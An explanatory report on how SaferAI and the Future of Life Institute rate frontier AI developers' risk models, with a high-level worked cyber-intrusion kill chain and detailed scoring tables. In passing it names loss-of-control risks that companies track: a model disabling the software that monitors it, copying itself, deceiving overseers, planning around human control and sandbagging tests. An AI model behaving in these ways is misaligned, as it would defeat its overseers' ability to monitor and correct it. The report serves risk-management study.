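# Outside ratings of how well frontier AI developers ground their risk assessments in explicit risk models

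## What a risk model is and who rates developers on it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of other companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Many of these companies publish a policy on how they find, measure and limit the catastrophic harms their models could cause, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Since 2024, outside organisations have scored the companies on these policies and on the test reports released with new models. Two nonprofits run the main efforts: SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology.

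Both raters score companies on many things, including information security, corporate governance and risk identification. Risk identification covers how a company decides which harms to guard against and whether it has worked out how its AI model could cause each one. A risk model is a worked-out account of how an AI model could cause a particular harm.

### From hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (here, something an AI model can do or tends to do) to a harm. Risk estimation then assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity, in numbers where the data allow and otherwise in categories such as "low" and "high". The paper calls for both, because estimation alone leaves out whole pathways to harm, and people need estimates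 to weigh one danger against another or against the cost of preventing it.

Most of these authors work at SaferAI, which is also one of the raters, but their definition is conventional. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many product-safety standards draw on, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In 1981, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick similarly broke risk down into what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

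AI companies more often say "threat model" than "risk model". Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat model" for scenarios with an adversary who intends the harm, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that people in frontier AI sometimes use it for any mapping of consequences. "Risk model" is less likely to mislead, because some of the scenarios that worry developers have no human attacker, such as an AI system disabling the software that monitors it.

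### A break-in, step by step

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) lists the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent and, for each, at least one scenario that could produce it. The outcome labelled Cyber 1 is the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice, with fully patched software and logins protected by a second factor. In the scenario, an AI system carries out the whole operation to extort a ransom or steal the company's critical intellectual property. It chains together network infiltration, sensitive data discovery, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement, either quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta's example of a capability that would enable this is professional-level success at complex capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately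 vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text.

This gives a pathway rather than just a category like "cyber risk", but it is only part of a risk model. Meta does not specify who attacks, how often they try or how much damage a successful attack does, and it holds back the detailed steps while it considers how to balance transparency and security.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides a structure for the missing parts. It defines each scenario by an actor, a target and a vector (the route of the attack), then estimates four factors: the number of actors, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. One of its nine scenarios is similar to Meta's. A criminal group breaks into a large enterprise through a flaw in a public-facing application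 and extorts the victim twice, typically by encrypting its data and threatening to leak a copy. The group is in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the top operations of the most capable states.

The table lists Meta's five techniques in a plausible order and gives each a chance of success for attackers who have no useful AI. The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic and don't come from Meta or from Murray and colleagues.

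| Step | What the attackers must do | AI capability that would help | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network infiltration | Gain a first foothold despite patches and second factors | Finding unknown flaws; writing convincing phishing messages | 20% |
| Privilege escalation | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | Exploiting software flaws and poor configuration | 50% |
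| Lateral movement | Get from the first machine to the ones that matter | Mapping a network and planning across many machines unnoticed | 25% |
| Data discovery | Recognise which files are valuable | Reading and sorting documents in bulk | 80% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out before the defenders react | Evading detection tools | 50% |

Each percentage stands for the chance of that step given that the earlier steps worked. Multiplied together they come to 1%. Suppose that 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year on companies of this kind, and that a successful attack costs the victim $10 million. Then:

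expected annual loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success = 20 × 10 × 0.01 × $10 million = $20 million

If the groups get an AI model that only reads documents well, and it raises the success rate of data discovery from 80% to 100%, the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 1% to 1.25% and the expected loss rises from $20 million to $25 million. If the model can instead find its way through a network, and raises the success rate of lateral movement from 25% to 75%, the expected loss triples to $60 million. If it makes no step easier but runs attacks unattended, so that each group makes 50 attempts a year instead of 10, the expected loss reaches $100 million.

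Help with one step can multiply the total risk by at most one divided by that step's current chance of success. This limit is 1.25 for data discovery and 4 for lateral movement, which is why bottlenecks, the steps attackers are least likely to complete, matter most. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues don't break down any step that attackers already complete nearly every time, since the extra detail would barely change the result.

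Their own procedure is much more elaborate than this sketch. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, and estimate a baseline without AI from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then ask for new estimates that assume the attackers' AI can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave these estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the rest, the team experimented with using language models in place of the experts. Each estimate has a range, and the team repeatedly samples at random from these ranges to get a distribution of possible annual losses.

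In seven of the nine scenarios, the total was higher with the AI of the time than without it. The experts disagreed far more about quantities (groups, attempts, losses) than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems. The method also assumes that each step either succeeds or fails and that every step must succeed, which is not always true of real intrusions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they argue for publishing them because people can dispute a number. Someone who doubts the $60 million above can point to the 75% and explain why it is too high, which is hard to do with a phrase like "significant uplift".

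### Which test, which result, which safeguard

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, around the release of its model Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) reported on April 8. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* redefines Cyber 1 as an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so the scenario now ends in a harm rather than a compromised network. The framework also describes a testing procedure that shows a risk model in use.

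Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model succeeds on fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates its risk under Cyber 1 as "moderate or lower" and does not require more realistic tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high", holds back deployment and moves on to harder tests. One tests whether the model can attack a network of several machines with standard defences, from first access through to the objective. Another tests whether it can automate any single step that Meta's analysis has identified as a current bottleneck for attackers. A model that completes even one corporate-scale attack from end to end without setting off an alert would count as high risk.

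Only someone with a risk model can write the bottleneck test, because whether a step is a bottleneck depends on the rest of the chain. In the invented example, evaluators following the test would start with infiltration and lateral movement and could leave document reading for later.

The chain also helps in choosing safeguards. For a model that passes its threshold, Meta would consider measures including strict rate limits, identity controls, abuse monitoring, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and early access for defenders such as major software providers. These act on different factors. Rate limits reduce the number of attempts, identity controls reduce the number of attackers, and classifiers reduce the help available at a given step. Early access lets defenders fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. A safeguard that brings lateral movement back down from 75% to 25%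 cuts the expected loss from $60 million to $20 million, while one that only blocks help with sorting documents cuts it far less. Murray and colleagues object to the usual industry practice, in which a capability threshold triggers a set of safeguards, because nobody can tell how much risk the safeguards remove if nobody measures it.

A written-out chain also makes a company's omissions easier to find. Meta lists phishing at massive scale among the capabilities that could enable Cyber 1. But capture-the-flag challenges do not measure phishing, and a model that does poorly on them can finish the Cyber 1 procedure with a "moderate or lower" rating. Meta assesses scams under a separate fraud scenario, but that assessment may or may not catch phishing as a way into a company network.

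Developers often cite scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, but a benchmark score alone is not a risk model. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks and that its successor Claude 4.5 solved 60%. That is a large gain in skill within a year, but the scores don't show whether successful ransomware attacks would triple, increase tenfold or stay the same. Meta classes Cybench among its simple challenges, which have a single target, minimal defences and no lateral movement, so the benchmark would miss one of the two steps that hold attackers back most in the example above.

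A test of this kind, called a dangerous capability evaluation, establishes whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores inputs to a risk model, not its output. A very low score can still be reassuring, but only if the attack requires the skill it measures, which is itself a claim about the path to harm.

The frontier developers' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives similar advice. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies set out clear "kill chains", the sequences of steps an attacker must take, and update them regularly as attackers change their methods.

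### The documents, and the promise made in Seoul

Outsiders cannot attend a company's threat modeling workshops, so they rely on three kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is the company's standing policy, like Meta's two documents above. A model card, or system card, reports the tests the developer ran on a particular model and their results. Survey answers are the company's replies to a rater's written questions.

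METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and companies began to publish them voluntarily that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four more signatories since then, and twelve published frameworks by December 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Meta, one of the original signatories, published its framework about nine months after signing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published one, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. Alibaba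 and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. The frameworks now have some legal weight, since rules in California and the European Union refer to them.

The choice of documents affects what a rating measures. For its first ratings, SaferAI read everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers, but for the study by Stelling and colleagues it read only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework commits a company to future practice, whereas a model card records what it did once, and that counting every publication favours large companies that publish a lot. Their example is Anthropic, which described open-ended red teaming (probing a model for harms nobody has listed in advance) in research from 2022. If the current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether it continues or was a single experiment.

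The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on evidence beyond companies' frameworks, so it can also grade companies that have none. Institute staff gathered model cards, research papers, benchmark results and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. The section on risk assessment looks at tests companies have carried out, not at what they have promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey; xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not.

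### The ratings so far

SaferAI's researchers score documents against fixed criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as set out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The Index relies on a panel of outside experts who award letter grades. Their publications to date:

- October 2024: SaferAI's first ratings, based on all public documents.
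- December 2024: the first AI Safety Index.
- July 2025: SaferAI's second round of ratings.
- Summer 2025: the second AI Safety Index.
- Winter 2025: the third AI Safety Index.
- December 2025, revised March 2026: the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, which covers twelve frameworks and 65 criteria.
- Summer 2026: the fourth AI Safety Index, published in July, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators.

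## How SaferAI scores risk identification and risk modeling

SaferAI's researchers score a safety framework by how closely it matches one account of good risk management, set out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, nearly all of them at SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues turned that account into 65 criteria. A company can lose marks wherever its policy departs from the account, even if it has good reasons for doing so.

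### The account behind the criteria

Campos and colleagues drew on a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who found five steps common to risk management in most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and monitoring. They regrouped these into four components, beginning with risk identification. In the second, risk analysis and evaluation, a company decides how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. Raz and Hillson put governance under planning, but Campos and colleagues made it a separate component because AI has little regulation and its risk management is new.

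The technique for tracing paths to harm comes from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. This combines event trees, which start with a problem such as a burst pipe and branch forward through what could follow, with fault trees, which start with the disaster and work backward to the failures that could cause it. Banks, like nuclear operators and airlines, have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and SaferAI looks for all of these when it rates governance.

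The criteria repeatedly use three terms from the paper. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a severity and a probability. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, such as a model's results on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed. Companies should set KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs, so that once a model crosses the KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the KCI threshold.

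The risk model links the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold. In the invented example, an AI model raised attackers' success at lateral movement from 25% to 75%, and the expected annual loss to $60 million. The KRI threshold is the test result that indicates a model gives this much help. If the developer will accept a loss of only $30 million, the safeguards must hold success at lateral movement to 37.5%, which means removing three-quarters of the model's help. That level of protection is the KCI threshold. If the developer would accept $40 million, the safeguards would need to remove only half of the help. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, but only with a risk model that specifies how much a given amount of help adds to the loss.

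Quantifying those links is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. Such a survey could establish, for example, which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company.

They also argue that a company can do most of this work before the final training run. It can build its risk models, choose a tolerance, set the thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need. Only measuring KRIs and open-ended red teaming have to wait for the model. It is therefore reasonable to look for risk models in a policy published long before the AI models it will cover.

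### How a passage becomes a mark

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions that match the four components, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification has nine criteria, analysis and evaluation 15, treatment 21 and governance 20. Because risk identification has the fewest criteria, each one tends to count for more. The two criteria with the most weight, at 5% each, concern known risks.

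Every criterion comes with a checklist of what a framework should contain, and the researchers give it one of seven marks:

- 0%: the framework does not mention the subject.
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the subject.
- 25%: it deals with part of the subject in little detail.
- 50%: it has a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: it gives substantial detail and leaves minor gaps.
- 90%: it is comprehensive, down to unusual cases.
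- 100%: it meets the highest standard the researchers can imagine.

The scoring steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to distinguish two middling efforts. With few exceptions, the checklists do not assign marks to individual items. A researcher compares the relevant passage with the list and decides which description fits best.

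A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it, although Stelling and colleagues set no fixed deduction for weaker wording. NVIDIA, for instance, says that it may test for "emerging risks", and it got 10% for its internal search for unknown risks. The reasoning is that a framework lets staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, which they can't do if the company has kept its options open. Some criteria also give companies another way to score. For example, a company that describes no robust evaluation of its own can still get full marks if it commits to having outsiders do the evaluation.

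One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team discussed them until little disagreement remained. When a company revised its framework during the study, the team rescored the affected criteria. All of them were authors of the study, which doesn't report how often the first scorer and the reviewers disagreed. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

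The team published its working, which is the best protection against error. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, readers can see the score, any passages it was based on, the reasoning, and suggestions for improvement. The published material runs to more than 100,000 words, on frameworks that total a little over 100 pages. It also lets readers find mistakes. For example, Amazon got 25% for its coverage of known risks, and the explanation lists "CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the areas Amazon covers, but then lists nuclear and radiological risks among those it leaves out.

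### Known risks and unknown ones

The first two criteria concern risks that researchers have already described. To score high on coverage, a framework should include cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, which SaferAI takes to include AI systems that automate AI research. It should also divide loss of control into more specific risks, such as a model copying itself to other computers or deceiving its overseers. Companies get further credit for citing the literature or taxonomy they used.

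A company may leave one of these risks out if it explains why. The original paper recommends excluding a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. SaferAI's checklist is more permissive and accepts support from academic literature, from the company's own threat analysis if the company is open about it, or from named outside experts. A score above 50% for justified exclusions would also make up for gaps in coverage, but no company has scored that high.

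SaferAI's raters want more explanation than Cohere, a Canadian developer, gives for excluding radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere argues that studies of these risks are methodologically immature and often lack "clear theoretical threat models". This reason is arguable, but it earned only 10%, and Cohere does not explain what evidence would change its position.

Companies that exclude nothing can also earn the marks for exclusions if they break loss of control down into subcategories. Google DeepMind comes closest. Stelling and colleagues call it the only company to cover all four areas and credit it with separating out instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to plan around human control in pursuit of some goal. They still gave it 10% for exclusions, presumably because one subcategory did not seem enough. This is one of the most consequential single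 judgements on the scorecard, since full marks would add 18 points to Google DeepMind's risk identification score of 22% and put it ahead of every other company.

The next two criteria concern risks that nobody has described yet. Before deploying a model, a company needs a process for finding new kinds of danger or new paths to familiar ones. Campos and colleagues give long context windows as an example of a new path. A developer might have modeled biological risk on the assumption that a model can only help with what it learned in training. That assumption fails once users can give the model many technical papers to read, because it can then help with what those papers contain.

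SaferAI gives 70% of the marks for identifying unknown risks to the company's own search and 30% to a search by outsiders. For both, the company's framework should describe the searchers' expertise, time, resources and access to the model, and explain why these are adequate. Red teaming against a fixed list of harms does not count, however thorough it is. No company scored above 10% on either criterion.

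### The five risk modeling criteria

Two of the five criteria account for most of the score's weight. They cover whether a company has published risk models for all the risks it tracks and how it produces those models.

To get full marks on publication, a company has to publish a risk model for every domain, including the scenarios it decided not to prioritise. It also has to explain why it thinks it has mapped all the important pathways and list the experts it consulted. It may remove dangerous details, so it should not lose marks just for keeping the steps of an attack secret. Meta and xAI share the highest mark, 50%. Meta earns it with scenarios like the network break-in described earlier. xAI sets out five concrete steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the only published risk model in any of the twelve frameworks.

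SaferAI gives marks for method to companies that commit to a structured way of searching for pathways, such as event trees, fault trees or fishbone diagrams, which sort the possible causes of an event into categories. A company that consults experts should explain how it drew out their views. The method should end in discrete steps that someone could measure. A statement such as "We work with experts to understand threats" does not let a reader judge whether the experts would have found the phishing route into Meta's corporate network. Meta again has the highest mark, at 50%, and xAI has 0% because it gives its results without describing the method that produced them.

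Two lower-weighted criteria cover updates to the risk models. A company should commit to revising them when red teaming or another evaluation turns up something new. Some findings call for many revisions at once. For example, signs of instrumental reasoning would probably affect the models for several harms.

A company should also estimate the severity and probability of each risk model, in words or numbers, as if there were no safeguards, then publish the estimates and concentrate on the worst combinations. Stelling and colleagues report that no company publishes severity or probability scores for its risk models. Cohere has the highest mark for this criterion, 75%, and NVIDIA has 50%, because the raters gave credit for a related practice. Cohere rates broad harms as low, medium, high or very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood by severity and observability, but neither connects its ratings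 to scenarios.

The last of the five is outside validation. Independent experts should review the risk models and be accountable for their opinions, or the company should justify relying on its own staff. Anthropic's 50% is based largely on a statement that it expects security audits to include independent validation of threat modeling. That statement covers the theft of its models, but the company makes no similar statement about its main risk domains, such as biological weapons.

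### Whether the thresholds follow

A company could have excellent risk models and still ignore them when it sets its thresholds. SaferAI checks for this with criterion 2.2.3, in the analysis and evaluation dimension, which requires a company to show that each pair of thresholds keeps the remaining risk below its risk tolerance.

In the invented example, the developer would need evidence that the safeguards remove three-quarters of the model's help with lateral movement. It would also state its confidence in that figure, and would probably aim higher, say at 85%, to allow for error. It would then carry the result through the rest of the chain to the $30 million. The argument can be qualitative, but it has to combine measurable steps and rest on test results as well as reasoning.

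The company also can't appeal to its competitors. Anthropic's May 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. That may well be right about Anthropic's share, but it doesn't help determine whether the total risk is acceptable, which is the purpose of a tolerance. OpenAI has a similar clause.

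No company scored above 50% on this criterion. Google DeepMind scored highest because it gives reasons for matching particular security levels to particular capabilities. For instance, it recommends strong protection against theft for models that speed up AI research, on the grounds that thieves could use them to build even more powerful models.

### Adding up the marks

Within risk identification, known risks carry 40% of the weight, unknown risks 20% and risk modeling 40%. SaferAI chose these weights based on its own judgement of what matters most. The table shows how Meta's and OpenAI's marks convert into scores. Each criterion's points are its mark multiplied by its weight.

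| Criterion | Share of risk identification score | Meta's mark | Meta's points | OpenAI's mark | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known risks (1.1.1) | 20% | 25% | 5.0 | 75% | 15.0 |
| Justifies exclusions (1.1.2) | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Searches for unknown risks internally (1.2.1) | 14% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Has outsiders search for them (1.2.2) | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
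| Publishes risk models (1.3.1) | 16% | 50% | 8.0 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Defines a modeling method (1.3.2.1) | 11.2% | 50% | 5.6 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Feeds in red-team findings (1.3.2.2) | 2.4% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Prioritises by severity and probability (1.3.2.3) | 2.4% | 25% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Has outsiders validate the models (1.3.3) | 8% | 25% | 2.0 | 25% | 2.0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | 23.2 | | 32.4 |

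OpenAI has the highest risk identification score of the twelve companies, at 32%, while Meta scores 23%. But Meta scores 41% on the risk modeling criteria, more than twice OpenAI's 18%. About 16 of Meta's 23 points come from risk modeling, while 25 of OpenAI's 32 come from describing and justifying its list of known risks. The risk identification score therefore ranks OpenAI above Meta even though Meta has done more to explain how its models could cause harm.

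The order also depends on the weights, and SaferAI's are not the only reasonable choice. If SaferAI raised the weight on risk modeling from 40% to 60%, lowered the weight on known risks by the same amount, and kept unknown risks at 20%, Meta would score about 28% and OpenAI about 24%. They would tie if risk modeling were weighted at about 54%.

Each weight in the table counts for a quarter as much in the overall score. Risk modeling makes up 40% of one quarter of that score, or 10%. Criterion 2.2.3 adds 3.25%, since it is 20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of another quarter. A criterion in the treatment dimension on updating risk models after a model's release adds about 0.6%. Altogether, about 14% of a company's overall score depends on risk modeling. A company with full marks on all five risk modeling criteria and zero on the other 60 would score 10%, below the median of 18%.

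SaferAI's criterion for estimating the severity and probability of a company's own risk scenarios is worth only 0.6% of the overall score. That is less than the 0.8% for a strong "tone from the top", meaning language that shows the company's commitment to managing risk. This low weight looks odd, because SaferAI argues strongly for quantifying risk. It does reward estimates elsewhere, in criterion 2.2.3 and the criteria for a quantified risk tolerance.

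A disagreement between raters on a single criterion would change a company's risk modeling score much more than its overall score. If a second rater gave Meta's published scenarios 75% where the first gave 50%, Meta's risk modeling score would rise by ten points, its risk identification score by four, and its overall score by one. Small gaps between companies on risk modeling, such as xAI's 31% and Anthropic's 29%, therefore mean very little.

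### From all public documents to frameworks alone

In its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI scored companies from 0 to 5 on risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation, but not on governance. It considered everything a company had published. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by the second round, in July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentage scores and 65 criteria, and rated only the companies' frameworks.

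Stelling and colleagues give a third reason for reading only frameworks. Model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently. They describe the choice as trading scope for rigour.

The drawback of this trade-off is greatest in the criteria for unknown risks. Campos and colleagues recommend OpenAI's 2024 model card for GPT-4o as a good foundation for open-ended red teaming. Under the current rules, OpenAI gets 0% for its search for unknown risks because its framework contains no commitment to repeat such work. Both judgements can be correct, since the 0% does not mean that OpenAI never looks for unexpected dangers.

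The biggest change in the series was the switch from rating all documents to rating frameworks, but the criteria have also changed since then. A sheet published by the Future of Life Institute lists five companies' July 2025 marks for risk identification. It gives known risks, unknown risks and risk modeling the same weights as the later study by Stelling and colleagues, but it has 12 criteria where the study has nine. Five of the 12 dealt with unknown risks, including one for a company's promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings, which the study moved to the treatment dimension. In the institute's second sheet, on analysis and evaluation, several criteria required thresholds or tolerances for "most" risks, whereas the study requires them for all.

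Scores fell even on criteria that kept their names. On criterion 2.2.3, Meta and OpenAI both fell from 50% to 25%, and Meta's overall score for risk modeling fell from 69% to 41%. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's score most likely fell because SaferAI became stricter. The team writes that it keeps its methodology fixed so that observers can track companies over time. That may be true of future rounds, but the methodology changed between July 2025 and the study, so a drop in a company's score over that period is weak evidence that its policy got worse.

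## What SaferAI's scores show from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic ranked first in each of the first three editions of SaferAI's ratings, but scored below 50% each time. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the overall scores hardly changed, but the component scores for risk modeling changed a great deal.

### Three editions

SaferAI released its first ratings on October 2, 2024, scoring six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), published in TIME, reported that Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate", and that xAI got 0. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, explained that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management and said he hoped it would do so within six months. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025.

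In the second edition, published on July 17, 2025, SaferAI scored only the companies' frameworks, as percentages, and rated none above "weak". Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the first edition. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, to 35%. The drop is poor evidence that Anthropic got worse, because SaferAI had stopped giving credit for research papers and system cards and had started scoring governance.

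The third edition is Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, revised in March 2026. Overall scores for the twelve companies assessed range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | "very weak" | 22% | 21% |
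| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral AI | "very weak" | no framework to rate | no framework to rate |

The other seven companies in the March 2026 edition are G42 (24%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

These scores are already out of date for some companies. SaferAI rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. Both companies were among the top three on risk modeling. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index mentions a July 2026 update to SaferAI's ratings, so the March figures may not be the latest.

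### Risk identification, company by company

The table shows the March 2026 scores for risk identification and its three parts. The last row is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching the best mark any company received on each criterion.

| Company | Risk identification | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 63% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 38% | 0% | 29% |
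| Meta | 23% | 18% | 0% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 43% | 0% | 13% |
| xAI | 22% | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| G42 | 17% | 25% | 7% | 15% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 18% | 7% | 14% |
| Magic | 12% | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| Amazon | 11% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 0% | 5% |
| Naver | 7% | 13% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Median | 16% | 21% | 0% | 14% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 63% | 10% | 49% |

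A company's overall score does not reliably predict its scores in these columns. Microsoft matches the median overall, at 18%, but shares last place on risk identification, because most of its marks come from its safeguards and governance. xAI, by contrast, does well on risk identification but gets only 5% for risk treatment, the lowest score of the twelve.

OpenAI leads because of its work on known risks. It tracks several categories of loss of control, including long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Most companies cover two to four of the main areas and don't explain why they leave out the others.

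OpenAI's lead over Meta on risk identification depends heavily on their scores for justifying which risks they exclude. OpenAI got 50% and Meta got 10%, although Stelling and colleagues credit both companies with publishing their criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, severe and "net new", and fault both for not showing why the excluded risks fail to meet them. The raters may have seen a real difference in how fully the two companies explained their exclusions. If Meta had also received 50%, OpenAI's lead would have shrunk from nine points to one.

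### What earned Meta and xAI their marks

On risk modeling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%.

About 34 of Meta's 41 points come from its published scenarios and its account of how it produces them. Meta writes that it maps "the potential causal pathways" that could lead to each catastrophic outcome. Most of the remaining points are partial credit for involving outside experts.

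xAI got 20 points for its five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. It also commits to identifying the critical steps in major risk scenarios. It trails Meta mainly because it got 0% for method.

The remaining 10 points of xAI's score come from outside validation. Stelling and colleagues single out Anthropic on this criterion, but in their appendix they give xAI and G42 the same 50%. The criterion accounts for two-thirds of G42's risk modeling score of 15%, although G42's framework barely describes the work that outsiders check. G42 got 10% for publishing risk models and 0% for defining a method.

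Stelling and colleagues describe xAI's five steps as the only risk model in any of the frameworks, yet SaferAI gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA 25% each for publishing risk models. SaferAI must therefore give credit for something less than a worked-out path to harm. Anthropic, for example, promises to "make a compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models when one of its AI models requires comprehensive testing. Outsiders can infer from this promise that risk models should exist by then, but they can't use it to check one.

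### What almost every framework lacks

None of the twelve companies commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has described yet. Only NVIDIA, Amazon and G42 scored above zero on this criterion, Amazon and G42 for suggesting that red teaming may reveal new risks. Stelling and colleagues write that eight companies scored 0%, but their appendix shows nine.

This is partly a step backward. An earlier beta version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk, and OpenAI acknowledged there that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive." The current framework has no such workstream, so OpenAI no longer commits to this work, though it may still do it.

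Meta comes closest to having a process for new risks, although SaferAI credits it under risk treatment because the process covers models already in use. Meta describes periodic threat modeling workshops with experts, allows for entirely new risk domains, and commits to designing new tests for the scenarios that emerge. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for feeding new risks back into its risk models. The weakness is that Meta starts this process only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end. In the invented example, a model that tripled the expected loss by helping only with lateral movement would not trigger the process.

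No company publishes severity or probability scores for its risk models, so a reader can't tell which of Meta's scenarios worries the company most or which step in xAI's list is hardest for an attacker. The companies may have such estimates internally. Meta writes that it hopes sharing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, which suggests it does not yet consider the methods good enough.

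Companies also don't commit to using red-team findings to revise their risk models. NVIDIA scores 10% on this and the rest score 0%. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, "through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, it said it may update the safety case if monitoring after release makes that necessary. Its mark for using red-team findings fell from 10% to 0% after the change, but so did the marks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the new wording may not be the reason.

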